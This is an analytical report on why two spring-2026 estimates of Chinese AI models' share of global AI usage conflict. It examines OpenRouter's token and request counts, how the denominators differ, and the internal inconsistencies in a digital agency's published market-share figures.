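# Conflicting estimates of Chinese AI models' share of global traffic in May 2026

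## The two figures and the terms needed to compare them

Chinese AI models are language models from companies based in China, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. During 2025 and 2026, developers in many countries began building products on them, largely because they cost less than American models, and journalists and market analysts tried to estimate how much of the world's AI use they accounted for. No one has complete data on that use, because each company sees only the traffic on its own models, and firms that run downloaded models on their own machines don't have to report their use. Many published estimates therefore rely on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes a ranking of the most used ones.

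Two estimates circulated in spring 2026. One put Chinese models at more than 45% of the traffic on OpenRouter, in a report whose table adds up to about 60%. The other put them at up to 45% of all queries to AI systems, with no platform named. Readers may mistake the two for the same finding because both use the number 45, or think they contradict each other after adding up the table.

### What the two publishers wrote

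The OpenRouter estimate comes from *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026*, a market share report on ten Chinese companies that Digital Applied published on 12 April 2026. Digital Applied is a digital agency, and the report appeared on its blog, where articles end with an offer of a free consultation. The top of the page gives the "Chinese share of OpenRouter" as "45%+". According to the text, Xiaomi, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu, DeepSeek and StepFun together exceed 45% of total weekly volume, compared with less than 2% for Chinese providers a year earlier. The table lists 21.1% for Xiaomi, 13.9% for Alibaba, 8.1% for MiniMax, 5.6% each for Zhipu and DeepSeek, and 5.3% for StepFun, but gives no total. The other four companies (Moonshot, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent) have no percentage.

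The estimate for all AI systems appeared on 17 May in BB.LV's *Up to 45% of Queries to AI Systems Are Already Processed* (2026), a short unsigned item in which the Latvian news site relays another site, noworries.news. The first sentence credits unnamed analysts with the claim that Chinese AI platforms process "up to 45% of all queries to AI systems". The second credits noworries.news with the claim that MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot already compete in traffic volume with the largest American technology corporations. BB.LV attributes the growth to price, with Chinese models costing 10 to 20 times less than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not mention OpenRouter, give the period covered, or explain how anyone counted the queries.

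### Tokens, requests and money

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often only part of a word. Companies measure and bill most AI use in tokens. A request is one call to a model, whatever its length. Software makes these calls through the model provider's API, an interface for programs rather than the chat window that people use.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a bridge opened. The question might take 20 tokens and the answer 300, which makes one request of 320 tokens. Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent is a program that lets a model read files, change them and run tests. The model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the agent resends the relevant code and a record of the work so far. Forty steps, each with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, make 40 requests and 820,000 tokens. In both cases a person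 typed one instruction. In the programmer's case, "queries" could mean either that instruction or the 40 requests it produced.

These sizes are plausible. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic in *State of AI*, a study for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late 2025 the average request had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, and coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. Request sizes vary even more between applications. Codesota's *OpenRouter apps* (2026), a 30-day snapshot from August, lists 10.1 billion tokens and a second count of 71,000 for the coding agent Roo Code, and 6.2 billion tokens and a second count of 1.7 million for the chat application HammerAI. The second counts are probably requests, in which case Roo Code used about 142,000 tokens per request and HammerAI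 about 3,600.

Share can therefore be measured in three ways. Token share is a group of models' tokens divided by all tokens in the chosen total. Request share and spend share are the same ratio for requests and money. For example, a Chinese model might do the repair job above while an American model answers a hundred questions like the one about the bridge. At the list prices given by Digital Applied, MiniMax M2.7 costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 and $25.

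| Measure | Chinese model, one repair job | American model, 100 chat questions | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Tokens | 820,000 | 32,000 | 96% |
| Money | $0.26 | $0.76 | 26% |

If the two models swap jobs, the Chinese one has 71% of the requests and 4% of the tokens. So there is no fixed rate for converting a token share into a request share, because the rate depends on which models do the long jobs.

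### OpenRouter and its users

OpenRouter is a router, or gateway. A developer who wants to use models from five companies would normally open five accounts and write code for five APIs. A router offers one API and one bill, and passes each request to the model the developer has picked. OpenRouter says it offers hundreds of models, with automatic fallbacks. The company started in early 2023. OpenRouter (2026) reported on 28 May that weekly volume had risen from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months, with more than 8 million developers on the service. When OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe on 19 August, it gave its volume as more than 10 trillion tokens a day.

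Most of OpenRouter's heavy users are programs. The largest applications that let OpenRouter publish their usage include OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and the coding tools Kilo Code and Claude Code. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over half by the end of that year. They also found that over half of usage came from outside the United States, and that English made up 83% of tokens and simplified Chinese about 5%, so most of the traffic to Chinese models on OpenRouter does not come from Chinese people using domestic products. On 26 July, Fortune (2026) described the rankings as a record of usage in developer circles. They exclude people who use ChatGPT's own website and companies that call OpenAI's API directly.

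The same gap exists for open-weight models, and it matters more there because so many Chinese models are open-weight. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its maker or any other company with suitable hardware may sell access to it, and a firm can also run it privately, where neither the maker nor the routers can measure its use. Aubakirova and colleagues made this caveat for small models, which people most often host themselves. According to The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter*, OpenRouter first became popular with developers as a gateway to open-weight models. A model can also become open-weight after it goes on sale. The programmer Willison (2026), in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro was first sold through its maker's API, with a promise to release the weights by 4 November.

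### The Chinese developers

Eight companies appear repeatedly in the counts. Most of the details below come from Digital Applied. Those on MiniMax's origins come from *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, a late February 2026 article on the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, and those on models of autumn 2026 come from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

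- DeepSeek unsettled the American technology industry in 2025. Its open-weight V3.2 carried its OpenRouter traffic in April 2026; by October its V4.1 Flash led the whole ranking.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, calls its models Qwen. Some tables list "Qwen" as if it were the company.
- Xiaomi, best known for smartphones, makes the MiMo models. MiMo-V2-Pro, launched on 18 March 2026, was the most used model on OpenRouter in April.
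- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It released M2.5 in February and M2.7 in March.
- Zhipu AI uses the name Z.ai abroad, and both names stand for one company. Its GLM-5 is open-weight and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, which include K2.5, from January 2026.
- StepFun, also from Shanghai, had a free version of its Step 3.5 Flash on OpenRouter in April.
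- Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat. In April its Hunyuan models hardly figured on OpenRouter.

ByteDance and Baidu appear less often despite having many users. ByteDance's Doubao app, for example, has 155 million weekly users, but a router that serves developers would record almost none of them.

Sources disagree on which of these companies publish their models' weights. Digital Applied wrote in April that Xiaomi and MiniMax kept the weights of their flagship models closed, but ITC.ua had already described MiniMax as a developer of open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by 18 July the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

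### What must match before two shares conflict

Two estimates of Chinese models' share of AI use can contradict each other only if they use the same unit, denominator (the total that the share is part of), period and definition of "Chinese".

| Point | Digital Applied | BB.LV |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tokens | "Queries" |
| Denominator | All traffic on OpenRouter | All queries to AI systems |
| Period | A week in April 2026, dates not given | Not given |
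| "Chinese" | Six named companies | "Chinese artificial intelligence platforms", three named |

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, from November 2026, reports a weekly "call volume" of 210 trillion tokens. The unit is easy to lose when the figure is repeated, because readers unfamiliar with the industry would take "call volume" to mean the number of calls, and an editor shortening the sentence might well write "queries".

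Reports also change the denominator without saying so. The 61% in the headline of Gülen (2026), *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, covers only the ten most used models. According to ITC.ua, Chinese models had 5.3 trillion of those ten models' 8.7 trillion tokens. ITC.ua's own headline presented the same 61% as a share of the global market. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives almost the same percentage, but only for American businesses' tokens. The sum of the April table is also near 60%, but the three figures have different denominators, so their closeness is no evidence that any of them is right. In October, Global Times went further and presented OpenRouter's weekly total of 172 trillion tokens as the total for AI models worldwide.

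The period a figure covers matters because usage can change considerably within weeks on a platform whose volume grew fivefold in half a year. ITC.ua reported that MiniMax M2.5's token volume rose 197% from one week to the next in February. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) gave Xiaomi 22.3% on 1 April, and the agency's report of 12 April gave it 21.1%. The data may also be older than the publication date, so an item from May may repeat a count from February.

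The word "Chinese" can refer to a model's developer, to the company that hosts it, or to the people who use it. The developer is the most useful basis for these comparisons, so a Chinese model here is one developed by a company based in China, wherever it runs and whoever uses it. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 July that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to Chinese models to save money, and its traffic to those models counts as Chinese-model use under this definition. BB.LV's headline referred to Chinese models, but its text referred to Chinese platforms, which would exclude an American host serving DeepSeek's weights. Aubakirova and colleagues also classified models by where they were developed, but included those from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

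Derivatives are harder to classify. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses the word for models made by modifying a base model. For example, Composer 2, the model inside the Western coding tool Cursor, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied. Its tokens would go under Cursor in a count by product name but under Moonshot in a count by base model.

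## How OpenRouter counts usage

OpenRouter's public rankings list models and the companies that develop them, which OpenRouter calls authors. The rankings don't give totals by country. Anyone who reports a Chinese share has added up the rows they consider Chinese and divided by a total. The result depends on which rows and which total they chose, as well as on OpenRouter's counting rules.

### From a request to a place in the ranking

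OpenRouter ranks models by the sum of the prompt tokens they read and the completion tokens they write. Prompt tokens make up about 94% of the total, based on averages from Aubakirova and colleagues, so a model popular with coding agents can rank high even if it writes little.

Tokens aren't a uniform measure of text, because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The same page might come to 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another. OpenRouter uses the counts each provider reports, and warns in its data documentation that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. If Chinese models and all other models processed equal amounts of text, but the Chinese tokenizers cut it into 20% more pieces, the Chinese token share would be 1.2/2.2, or 55%, instead of 50%. With 20% fewer pieces, it would be 44%. The documentation gives no conversion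 factors, so analysts can't correct for this from the public data.

OpenRouter totals tokens by calendar day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), eight hours behind Chinese time. "This Week" on its leaderboard means the last seven complete days, not necessarily Monday to Sunday, so two reports on the same week may cover slightly different days. In late October, OpenRouter's weekly leaderboard showed 35.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, while Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* reported 33.6 trillion for 19 to 25 October.

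Before it computes any totals, OpenRouter removes requests that a user or an app keeps private. Its rules don't include the number of requests removed. If companies with private traffic preferred American models, for example, the public ranking would overstate the Chinese share, but nobody outside OpenRouter can check whether they do.

OpenRouter gives free and paid versions of a model separate rows, according to its *Daily token totals for top 50 models*. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which a mirror site copied on 12 May, Tencent's free Hy3 Preview was first with 2.07 trillion tokens a week and the paid version was fifth with 1.3 trillion. The split doesn't affect a Chinese total as long as both rows are visible, but the main chart has few rows, and a model with two can push another model off it. According to 世界新聞網's *中國AI模型使用度冠全球 連13周超美*, a July article in a Chinese-language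 newspaper, Tencent then withdrew the free version of Hy3 from OpenRouter. That version's weekly volume fell by 85% to 1.76 trillion tokens, and it dropped to ninth place, while the paid version was third with 3.94 trillion. Ninth is the last place on the chart, so if the free version had fallen one place further, its 1.76 trillion tokens would have moved from a Chinese row to one that doesn't show where models come from.

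### The models grouped as "Others"

OpenRouter's main chart, Top Models, names the nine most used models in each period and groups the rest as "Others". This group can include hundreds of models, which together often account for more tokens than the American models named on the chart. In September, OpenRouter described the cut-off as the top ten, perhaps counting "Others" as the tenth.

Let C be the tokens of the named Chinese models, F those of the named models from elsewhere, and O the tokens in "Others". Let q be the fraction of "Others" that belongs to Chinese models. Then:

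Chinese token share = (C + qO) / (C + F + O)

The chart gives C, F and O but not q. Setting q to 0 gives the lowest possible share and setting it to 1 the highest. Many reports avoid the problem by leaving "Others" out and publishing C / (C + F). This assumes that Chinese models have the same share of traffic among the little-used models as among the most used ones, because the full formula gives the same answer when q equals C / (C + F).

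The choice matters a great deal for May 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 陳 reported 25.7 trillion tokens for the week to 10 May in *單週狂飆7.5%！全球AI大模型調用量連三週走漲 騰訊這款模型蟬聯冠軍 中國規模是美國2.11倍*, with 7.94 trillion for Chinese models and 3.76 trillion for American ones. That leaves about 14 trillion not attributed to either country.

| Treatment of "Others" | Chinese token share, week to 10 May |
|---|---|
| None of it Chinese | 31% |
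| Left out of the total | 68% |
| All of it Chinese | 85% |

The Chinese share would be 45% if about a quarter of "Others" were Chinese and 60% if a little over half were, and either is conceivable.

陳 did not say that the two national sums covered only the models on the chart, but they almost certainly did. The figures belong to a weekly series that also counts how many weeks in a row Chinese models have been ahead of American ones. That count was 2 in this article, 13 in late July, 26 in late October and 31 at the end of November, rising by one for each week that passed. For the last of those weeks, *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*, from the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, made clear that the national sums covered the models on the chart, while the total of 252 trillion tokens covered the whole platform. Yicai Global likewise reported that six of the top nine models in the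 week to 22 November were Chinese, with 111.16 trillion tokens between them.

OpenRouter now offers a dataset with the 50 most used models of each day and one further row for all the others. This longer list makes "Others" smaller. OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) dates the dataset's launch to 26 May, after both disputed estimates had appeared. The data go back to 1 January 2025, though, so anyone with an OpenRouter API key can now recalculate the Chinese share for April or May. Some uncertainty would remain, since a model near the cut-off may have its own row one day and be counted in the combined row the next.

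In April, analysts had to work from the rankings page. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a snapshot from 14 April, used a year of that page's weekly token data by company and calculated shares as percentages of the top nine's combined volume.

Estimates for particular kinds of work are less reliable than these totals because OpenRouter sorts only a sample of requests into categories such as programming, roleplay or translation, then scales up the results to estimate weekly totals. Estimates of Chinese models' share of programming are therefore subject to sampling error, unlike figures for their share of all tokens.

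### What the analyst has to decide

Each row in the dataset contains a date, a model identifier and a number of tokens. The identifier begins with the author's name, such as "qwen" or "moonshotai", which the analyst has to match to a company, in these cases Alibaba and Moonshot. This is easy for most models but hard when the author is hidden.

Companies sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a false name before they announce it. The best-known case of early 2026 was Hunter Alpha, which appeared on 11 March. According to Digital Applied, many developers took it for a new DeepSeek model, and within a week it was processing 500 billion tokens a day. That rate equals 3.5 trillion tokens a week, roughly a sixth of the platform's volume at the time. On 18 March Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. An analyst calculating the Chinese share on 17 March had no sound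 basis for including or excluding the model. If the analyst had left it out, the same calculation a day later would have given a much higher figure.

OpenRouter still lists some models without naming their developer, which makes the Chinese share uncertain. In the 30 days to late October, Space Bunny Alpha processed 46.9 trillion tokens and came third on the monthly leaderboard, where OpenRouter gave its author as "stealth". Chinese models had 72% of the monthly top ten's tokens if Space Bunny Alpha was not Chinese and 82% if it was. The effect on request counts was smaller. In the week of 2 November, OpenRouter attributed 2.5% of requests to "Stealth" and 47.2% to named Chinese authors. A table from 2025 lists OpenRouter itself as an author with 5.5% of tokens, probably because test models ran under its name.

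Some analysts exclude traffic to free models because developers may send them work that they would never pay for. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, an analysis that circulated on the technology forum Hacker News, excludes MiMo-V2-Pro from 18 March to 2 April because Xiaomi was giving it away. Digital Applied's first April ranking fell within that period and put the model in first place, with 4.65 trillion tokens a week. The ranking listed a price of $0.30 per million tokens and did not mention a free offer.

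Over a longer period, the effect of free models seems modest. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of OpenRouter's data, put free Chinese models at about 10% of the platform's traffic. If Chinese models had half of all tokens, excluding the free ones from both the Chinese count and the total would reduce the Chinese share to 44%.

### The change from tokens to requests

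Besides its ranking of models, OpenRouter has a chart called Market Share, which compares the companies that make them. It is the obvious place to look for a national share, because it combines all of a company's models in one number. The chart's unit of measurement changed during 2026.

In copies of the rankings page from 15 March and 5 May, OpenRouter described the chart as a comparison of token share. Both copies list models that look older than the copies themselves, so they are weak evidence for the wording on those dates. The mirror site's copy from 12 May is better evidence. It also uses "token share", and its top models match that week's news reports, with Hy3 Preview first, Kimi K2.6 second and DeepSeek V4 Pro ninth. In a copy from 21 September, with data up to 15 September, OpenRouter described the chart as a comparison of "text request share", so it changed the unit at some point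 between 12 May and 21 September.

Digital Applied published both of its reports in April, so any shares it took from this chart were in tokens. BB.LV's item appeared on 17 May, only five days after the last copy with the old wording, so if its "queries" come from the Market Share chart, they were very probably tokens too. Anyone who now checks either figure against the chart will find a different quantity under the same heading.

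OpenRouter notes that CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, cited 97.5 million API requests in four weeks as a measure of a model's adoption. But neither request counts nor token counts measure how many people use a model or how much they spend on it.

### Requests and tokens in October 2026

In the week beginning 19 October, OpenRouter attributed 26.5% of text requests to DeepSeek, 10.7% to Z.ai, 4.7% to Qwen, 2.0% to MiniMax and 1.8% to Tencent, a total of 45.7% for these five Chinese developers. OpenAI had 18.5%, Anthropic 5.5% and Mistral 2.0%. Another 20.1% went to a developer whose name is missing from the text version of the chart, almost certainly Google. All other developers accounted for 8.3%, so the Chinese share of requests was between 45.7% and 54.0%.

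The 45.7% figure is weak evidence for the 45% from the spring, because the most used models changed in between. In May they were Hy3 Preview and Kimi K2.6. The October leader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only came out in September.

The same page also lists the week's ten most used models. Seven were Chinese, and they accounted for 98.7 trillion of the ten models' 121.4 trillion tokens, or 81%. That is a share of tokens among those ten models only, while the 45.7% is a share of all text requests on the platform.

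Separating the two effects requires the platform's total tokens. Global Times reported a total of 188 trillion for 19 to 25 October, including 93.54 trillion for Chinese models and 22.47 trillion for American ones. These national sums again cover only the nine models on the chart. GLM 5.3, also a Chinese model, was tenth on OpenRouter's leaderboard with 5.2 trillion tokens, which can be added to the Chinese sum.

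| Unit | Denominator | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Ten most used models | 81% |
| Tokens | Whole platform, nine models identified | at least 50% |
| Tokens | Whole platform, ten models identified | at least 52.5% |
| Requests | All text requests | 45.7% to 54.0% |

(The leaderboard's week differs from Global Times' by about a day, so the third row is approximate.)

Changing the denominator could lower the share from 81% to as little as 52.5%, which would account for most of the gap. The true platform-wide share was higher than 52.5% because "Others" also included Chinese models, such as StepFun's Step 5 Preview and an older version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those two were among the ten most used models on the latest day of the data, but not over the week.

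The effect of the unit is harder to isolate because the two platform-wide ranges overlap between 52.5% and 54.0%. The token share was very probably higher than the request share, though these data don't determine by how much. The two shares could be equal only if nearly all the small authors in the request count were Chinese and almost none of the remaining models in the token count were.

The difference between counting tokens and counting requests is clearer for individual companies. MiniMax's free M3.1 Flash alone had about 7% of the platform's tokens, but all of MiniMax's models together had only 2.0% of the requests, so the average MiniMax request must have been more than three times as long in tokens as the platform average. Tencent's Hy4 preview had nearly 5% of the tokens, while all Tencent models together had 1.8% of the requests. Google had about a fifth of the requests but no model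 in the top ten by tokens. DeepSeek's two leading models had 28% of the tokens, and the company as a whole had 26.5% of the requests, so the choice of unit may have mattered much less for DeepSeek, depending on how many tokens its older models added.

The total used to calculate the request share also omits some requests. In the same week, two versions of Jev, a model from the company Typesafe, received about 860 million requests in the "10K" band of OpenRouter's context-length chart. That was more than the four DeepSeek models listed there combined, yet Typesafe has no row in the Market Share chart. OpenRouter's documentation calls Jev a "decision model", and OpenRouter probably doesn't count calls to it as text requests. If it did, the Chinese share of requests would be below 45.7% before accounting for the smaller authors.

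## How Digital Applied reached its figures

The 60% figure comes from the table in Digital Applied's 12 April report. The agency didn't explain how it arrived at "45%+", but its other posts from that spring and surviving copies of OpenRouter's rankings page make it possible to work out most of what happened.

### The sum of the table

The last column below divides each company's tokens by its share, which gives the platform total that Digital Applied must have used.

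| Company | Tokens per week | Share | Implied platform total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 4.21 trillion | 21.1% | 20.0 trillion |
| Alibaba | 2.77 trillion | 13.9% | 19.9 trillion |
| MiniMax | 1.62 trillion | 8.1% | 20.0 trillion |
| Zhipu | 1.12 trillion | 5.6% | 20.0 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 1.11 trillion | 5.6% | 19.8 trillion |
| StepFun | 1.07 trillion | 5.3% | 20.2 trillion |
| Sum | 11.90 trillion | 59.6% | 20.0 trillion |

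All six rows imply a total of about 20 trillion tokens, with small differences due to rounding. The shares therefore have the same denominator and can be added. A combined share of 45% would be 9 trillion tokens, 2.9 trillion fewer than the six companies' total in the table.

The six companies' shares add up to 59.6%, so the headline's "exceed 45%" is true but an odd way to describe the total. Without Alibaba, the total would be 45.7%, but the agency named Alibaba as one of the six.

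The sum also leaves out Moonshot and ByteDance, because the table gives no percentages for them. According to Codesota, OpenRouter's weekly company data name only the nine largest companies. The six Chinese companies with percentages, plus OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make nine, so Moonshot and ByteDance probably fell just below the cut-off. The table labels both "Sub-rank", which fits this explanation.

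They would have needed only 0.4% of the platform's tokens, or 80 billion a week, to bring the Chinese total to 60%. A tenth of the 4.1% share that Digital Applied had given Moonshot on 1 April would have been enough. OpenAI had 7.5% in the April report, and Google and Anthropic averaged 13.3% and 12.3% in Codesota's data for the four weeks to mid-April. If all three had the same shares in the week of the table, the Chinese share could not have been higher than about 67%, even with every smaller company counted as Chinese.

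Digital Applied published no figure above 60% in its four posts on the subject between 1 April and 4 June. Readers can get 60% by adding figures in its table, and CNBC's "more than 60%" for May is a separate estimate.

### The repeated "45%+"

The agency's headline figure changed twice in April, while the data behind it changed only once.

| Date of post | Headline share | Sum of the Chinese companies' shares in the post |
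|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 45%+ | 51.2%, five companies |
| 4 April | 54% | No full list |
| 12 April | 45%+ | 59.6%, six companies |
| 4 June | 45%+ | No list |

Digital Applied's figures for Chinese models were already inconsistent on 1 April. Its chart listed 22.3% for Xiaomi, 9.2% for MiniMax, 8.8% for Alibaba, 6.8% for DeepSeek and 4.1% for Moonshot, and a note under the chart gave their sum as about 51.2%, but the headline figure at the top of the same page was "45%+". In the conclusion, the agency wrote that Chinese models processed more tokens than Western models combined, which fits the chart better than the headline. StepFun and Zhipu had no rows in the chart, so any tokens they had must have been in the 17.8% under "Others".

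Three days later, Digital Applied's *Xiaomi vs OpenAI* (2026) put the figure at 54% and presented it as a share of the global AI market. It named four Chinese companies: Xiaomi, Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Their shares in the later table add up to 48.7%, or 54.3% with Zhipu's, so the 54% was very probably the sum of those five. The agency labelled the remaining 46% "Western", which wrongly included the tokens of StepFun and any other Chinese company it had left out.

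The posts of 4 and 12 April share their main numbers: 21.1% for Xiaomi, 7.5% for OpenAI, and, for MiMo-V2-Pro, 4.79 trillion tokens a week and 25.5% of coding tokens. Yet the headline figure fell from 54% to "45%+" between the two dates, with no new data to justify the change. The figure in the longer report most likely came from the post of 1 April, as did the comparison to less than 2% a year before.

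Digital Applied's *OpenRouter June 2026* (2026) makes this more likely. The agency again put the share at more than 45% and named the same five companies in the same order and in almost the same words as on 1 April. It credited the chart to Codesota and TechTimes, although Codesota had counted 52%. By then the agency had raised its figure for OpenRouter's weekly volume from 20 trillion tokens to 25 trillion, and several of the leading models had changed. A new calculation could have produced 45% again, but that would have been quite a coincidence.

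All this is inference, since the agency has not explained the number. It may also have meant 45% as a cautious minimum. GMT8 Press (2026) reported on 6 April that the Chinese models listed in OpenRouter's ranking had 12.96 trillion of the platform's 27 trillion tokens in the previous week, or 48%. The growth rates it gave imply 43% for the week before. A writer with only these counts might have chosen "45%+" at the beginning of April. That could explain why the agency first used the figure, but it does not easily explain why the agency used it again on 12 April, above a table whose shares add up to much more.

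The post of 1 April is a poor source in other ways too. Digital Applied ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 2.18 trillion tokens a week. Copies of OpenRouter's leaderboard from about 1, 3 and 8 April list the model at 1.04, 1.01 and 1.04 trillion, with almost no change from one week to the next, so a different choice of week can't explain the gap. MiniMax M2.7 had 1.92 trillion in the post and 1.32 trillion in the copy from about 1 April. The post's top ten omits StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which was second in that copy with 1.43 trillion. The post also gave MiMo-V2-Pro's price as $0.30 per million tokens, but OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2026) lists $1 for input and $3 for output, the prices Digital Applied used later in the month.

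### Models with more tokens than their makers

The report of 12 April fits OpenRouter's data much better, but its own figures conflict. Digital Applied listed Xiaomi at 4.21 trillion tokens a week in the table but put MiMo-V2-Pro, one of Xiaomi's models, at 4.79 trillion in the text. Similarly, it gave 1.07 trillion for StepFun and 1.38 trillion for the company's Step 3.5 Flash model. A company's total can't be smaller than that of one of its models if both cover the same traffic over the same period.

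The model figures came from OpenRouter's leaderboard. A copy of the leaderboard from about 3 April lists all four figures the agency quoted: 4.79 trillion for MiMo-V2-Pro, 1.64 trillion for Qwen3.6 Plus Preview, 1.38 trillion for Step 3.5 Flash and 1.34 trillion for MiniMax M2.7. The data were therefore about nine days old when the report appeared. The company shares were no newer, because the agency had already published Xiaomi's 21.1% and OpenAI's 7.5% on 4 April.

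If the company totals came from an earlier week than the model totals, that would explain Xiaomi's row, because its traffic was growing quickly, but not StepFun's row or the platform total. Step 3.5 Flash had more tokens around 1 April than around 3 April, so an earlier week should have given StepFun a total higher than 1.38 trillion. GMT8 Press' figures imply 22.7 trillion tokens across the platform for the week to 29 March and 27 trillion for the week to 5 April, both well above the 20 trillion in Digital Applied's table.

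An unfinished week would explain both problems. The Market Share chart used weeks beginning on a Monday, at least in October, whereas the leaderboard covered seven complete days. If the chart did so in spring too, a reader on the evening of Friday 3 April would have seen about five days of data. Five sevenths of 27 trillion is 19.3 trillion, close to the implied total of 20 trillion. Five sevenths of Step 3.5 Flash's 1.38 trillion is 0.99 trillion, not far from StepFun's 1.07 trillion.

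MiniMax is another test, because two of its models were in heavy use. M2.7 had 1.34 trillion tokens a week in the copy from about 3 April, and M2.5 had 768 billion in the copy from about 1 April. Five sevenths of their combined 2.1 trillion is 1.5 trillion, compared with 1.62 trillion in the table. The agreement is only approximate, because traffic varies from day to day and the dates of the copies are estimates. Codesota's data also imply a lower average of about 19 trillion tokens a week for the four weeks to 14 April, but 14 April was a Tuesday, so they may include an unfinished week too.

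If this explanation is right, the token counts in the table are too low for a full week, but the shares are correct for the days they cover. The 59.6% also passes a rough check against the complete week to 5 April. To reach that share, Chinese models would have needed 16.1 trillion of the week's 27 trillion tokens. The listed Chinese models had 12.96 trillion and the listed American ones 3.03 trillion, which leaves 11 trillion for all other models. Unlisted Chinese models would have needed 3.1 trillion of those, a little over a quarter, which seems plausible given how many older and smaller models Chinese companies offered on OpenRouter.

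### The comparison with a year earlier

Digital Applied says the Chinese share was below 2% a year earlier, but the weekly company data that Codesota took from OpenRouter contradict this. In the first four weeks of Codesota's series, in spring 2025, DeepSeek had 12.5% of tokens and Alibaba's Qwen had 2.2%, or about 15% together. The total Chinese share may have been slightly higher, because Codesota's data show zero for any company outside the top nine.

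The agency's timeline from 1 April doesn't support the claim either. Digital Applied gave about 1.2% for October 2024, 10% for March 2025 and 25% for July 2025. The 1.2% probably comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, whose lowest weekly share for Chinese open-weight models was 1.2%, in late 2024. That low was about a year and a half old by April 2026, but the agency seems to have shortened the interval to a year. Its June post used both versions, giving "<2% in 2024" at the top of the page and stating in the text, in effect, that the share was below 2% until a year ago.

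One other source, Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), dates the low share even later, putting Chinese open-source labs at about 2% in mid-2025. Sacra researches private companies. Codesota's data deserve more weight here because they are weekly totals for each company. Sacra may have repeated the late-2024 figure with a later date, as Digital Applied apparently did.

The difference affects the estimated growth. A rise from 2% to 45% would multiply the share more than twentyfold within a year, while a rise from 15% to 60% would multiply it fourfold.

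The agency also misjudged the platform's growth, this time underestimating it. On 1 April it wrote that weekly volume had risen about fourfold in a year, from 5 trillion tokens. Codesota found elevenfold growth, and in its data the weekly volume in spring 2025 was about 1.7 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's own announcement in May implied that the platform had reached 5 trillion tokens a week only in late 2025.

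### Free previews and the age of the data

Much of the Chinese volume in the table came from free models. In its April report, Digital Applied attributed Xiaomi's success partly to a free preview that coding tools adopted as their default. OpenRouter also labelled Qwen3.6 Plus Preview and Step 3.5 Flash as free on its leaderboard. Xiaomi, Alibaba and StepFun together accounted for 8.05 trillion of the six companies' 11.9 trillion tokens. Excluding those three companies from both the Chinese sum and the platform total would give a Chinese share of 32%. Because all three also sold paid models, this exclusion gives only an upper limit for the effect of their free offers.

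Xiaomi's lead disappeared soon after its giveaway ended on 2 April. In a copy of OpenRouter's leaderboard from about 8 April, MiMo-V2-Pro's usage had fallen by 60% in a week, to 1.76 trillion tokens. A new free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus was first with 6.27 trillion, and the older free preview had another 1.18 trillion. So when Digital Applied called MiMo-V2-Pro the most used model "by a wide margin" on 12 April, Qwen3.6 Plus had already overtaken it.

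The combined Chinese share doesn't seem to have fallen. Chinese models had 75% of the top ten's tokens around 3 April and 82% around 8 April. Some developers may have moved from one free Chinese model to another. This makes the combined share more stable than any single company's share in the table, though it still depends on some Chinese company offering a popular model for free or very cheaply.

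The April table was also out of date by May because it had no percentage for Tencent, which released Hy3 Preview ten days after the report. OpenRouter's *Tencent* (2026) lists it as a free model from 22 April. The model held first place from 27 April to 11 May, according to Digital Applied's June post. CIW's *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent’s AI architecture starts to deliver* (2026), an article on Tencent's quarterly results, put its volume at 7.7 trillion tokens since 28 April. In the copy of the rankings from 12 May, the free and paid versions together had 3.37 trillion tokens a week, or about 13% of the platform's volume at the time.

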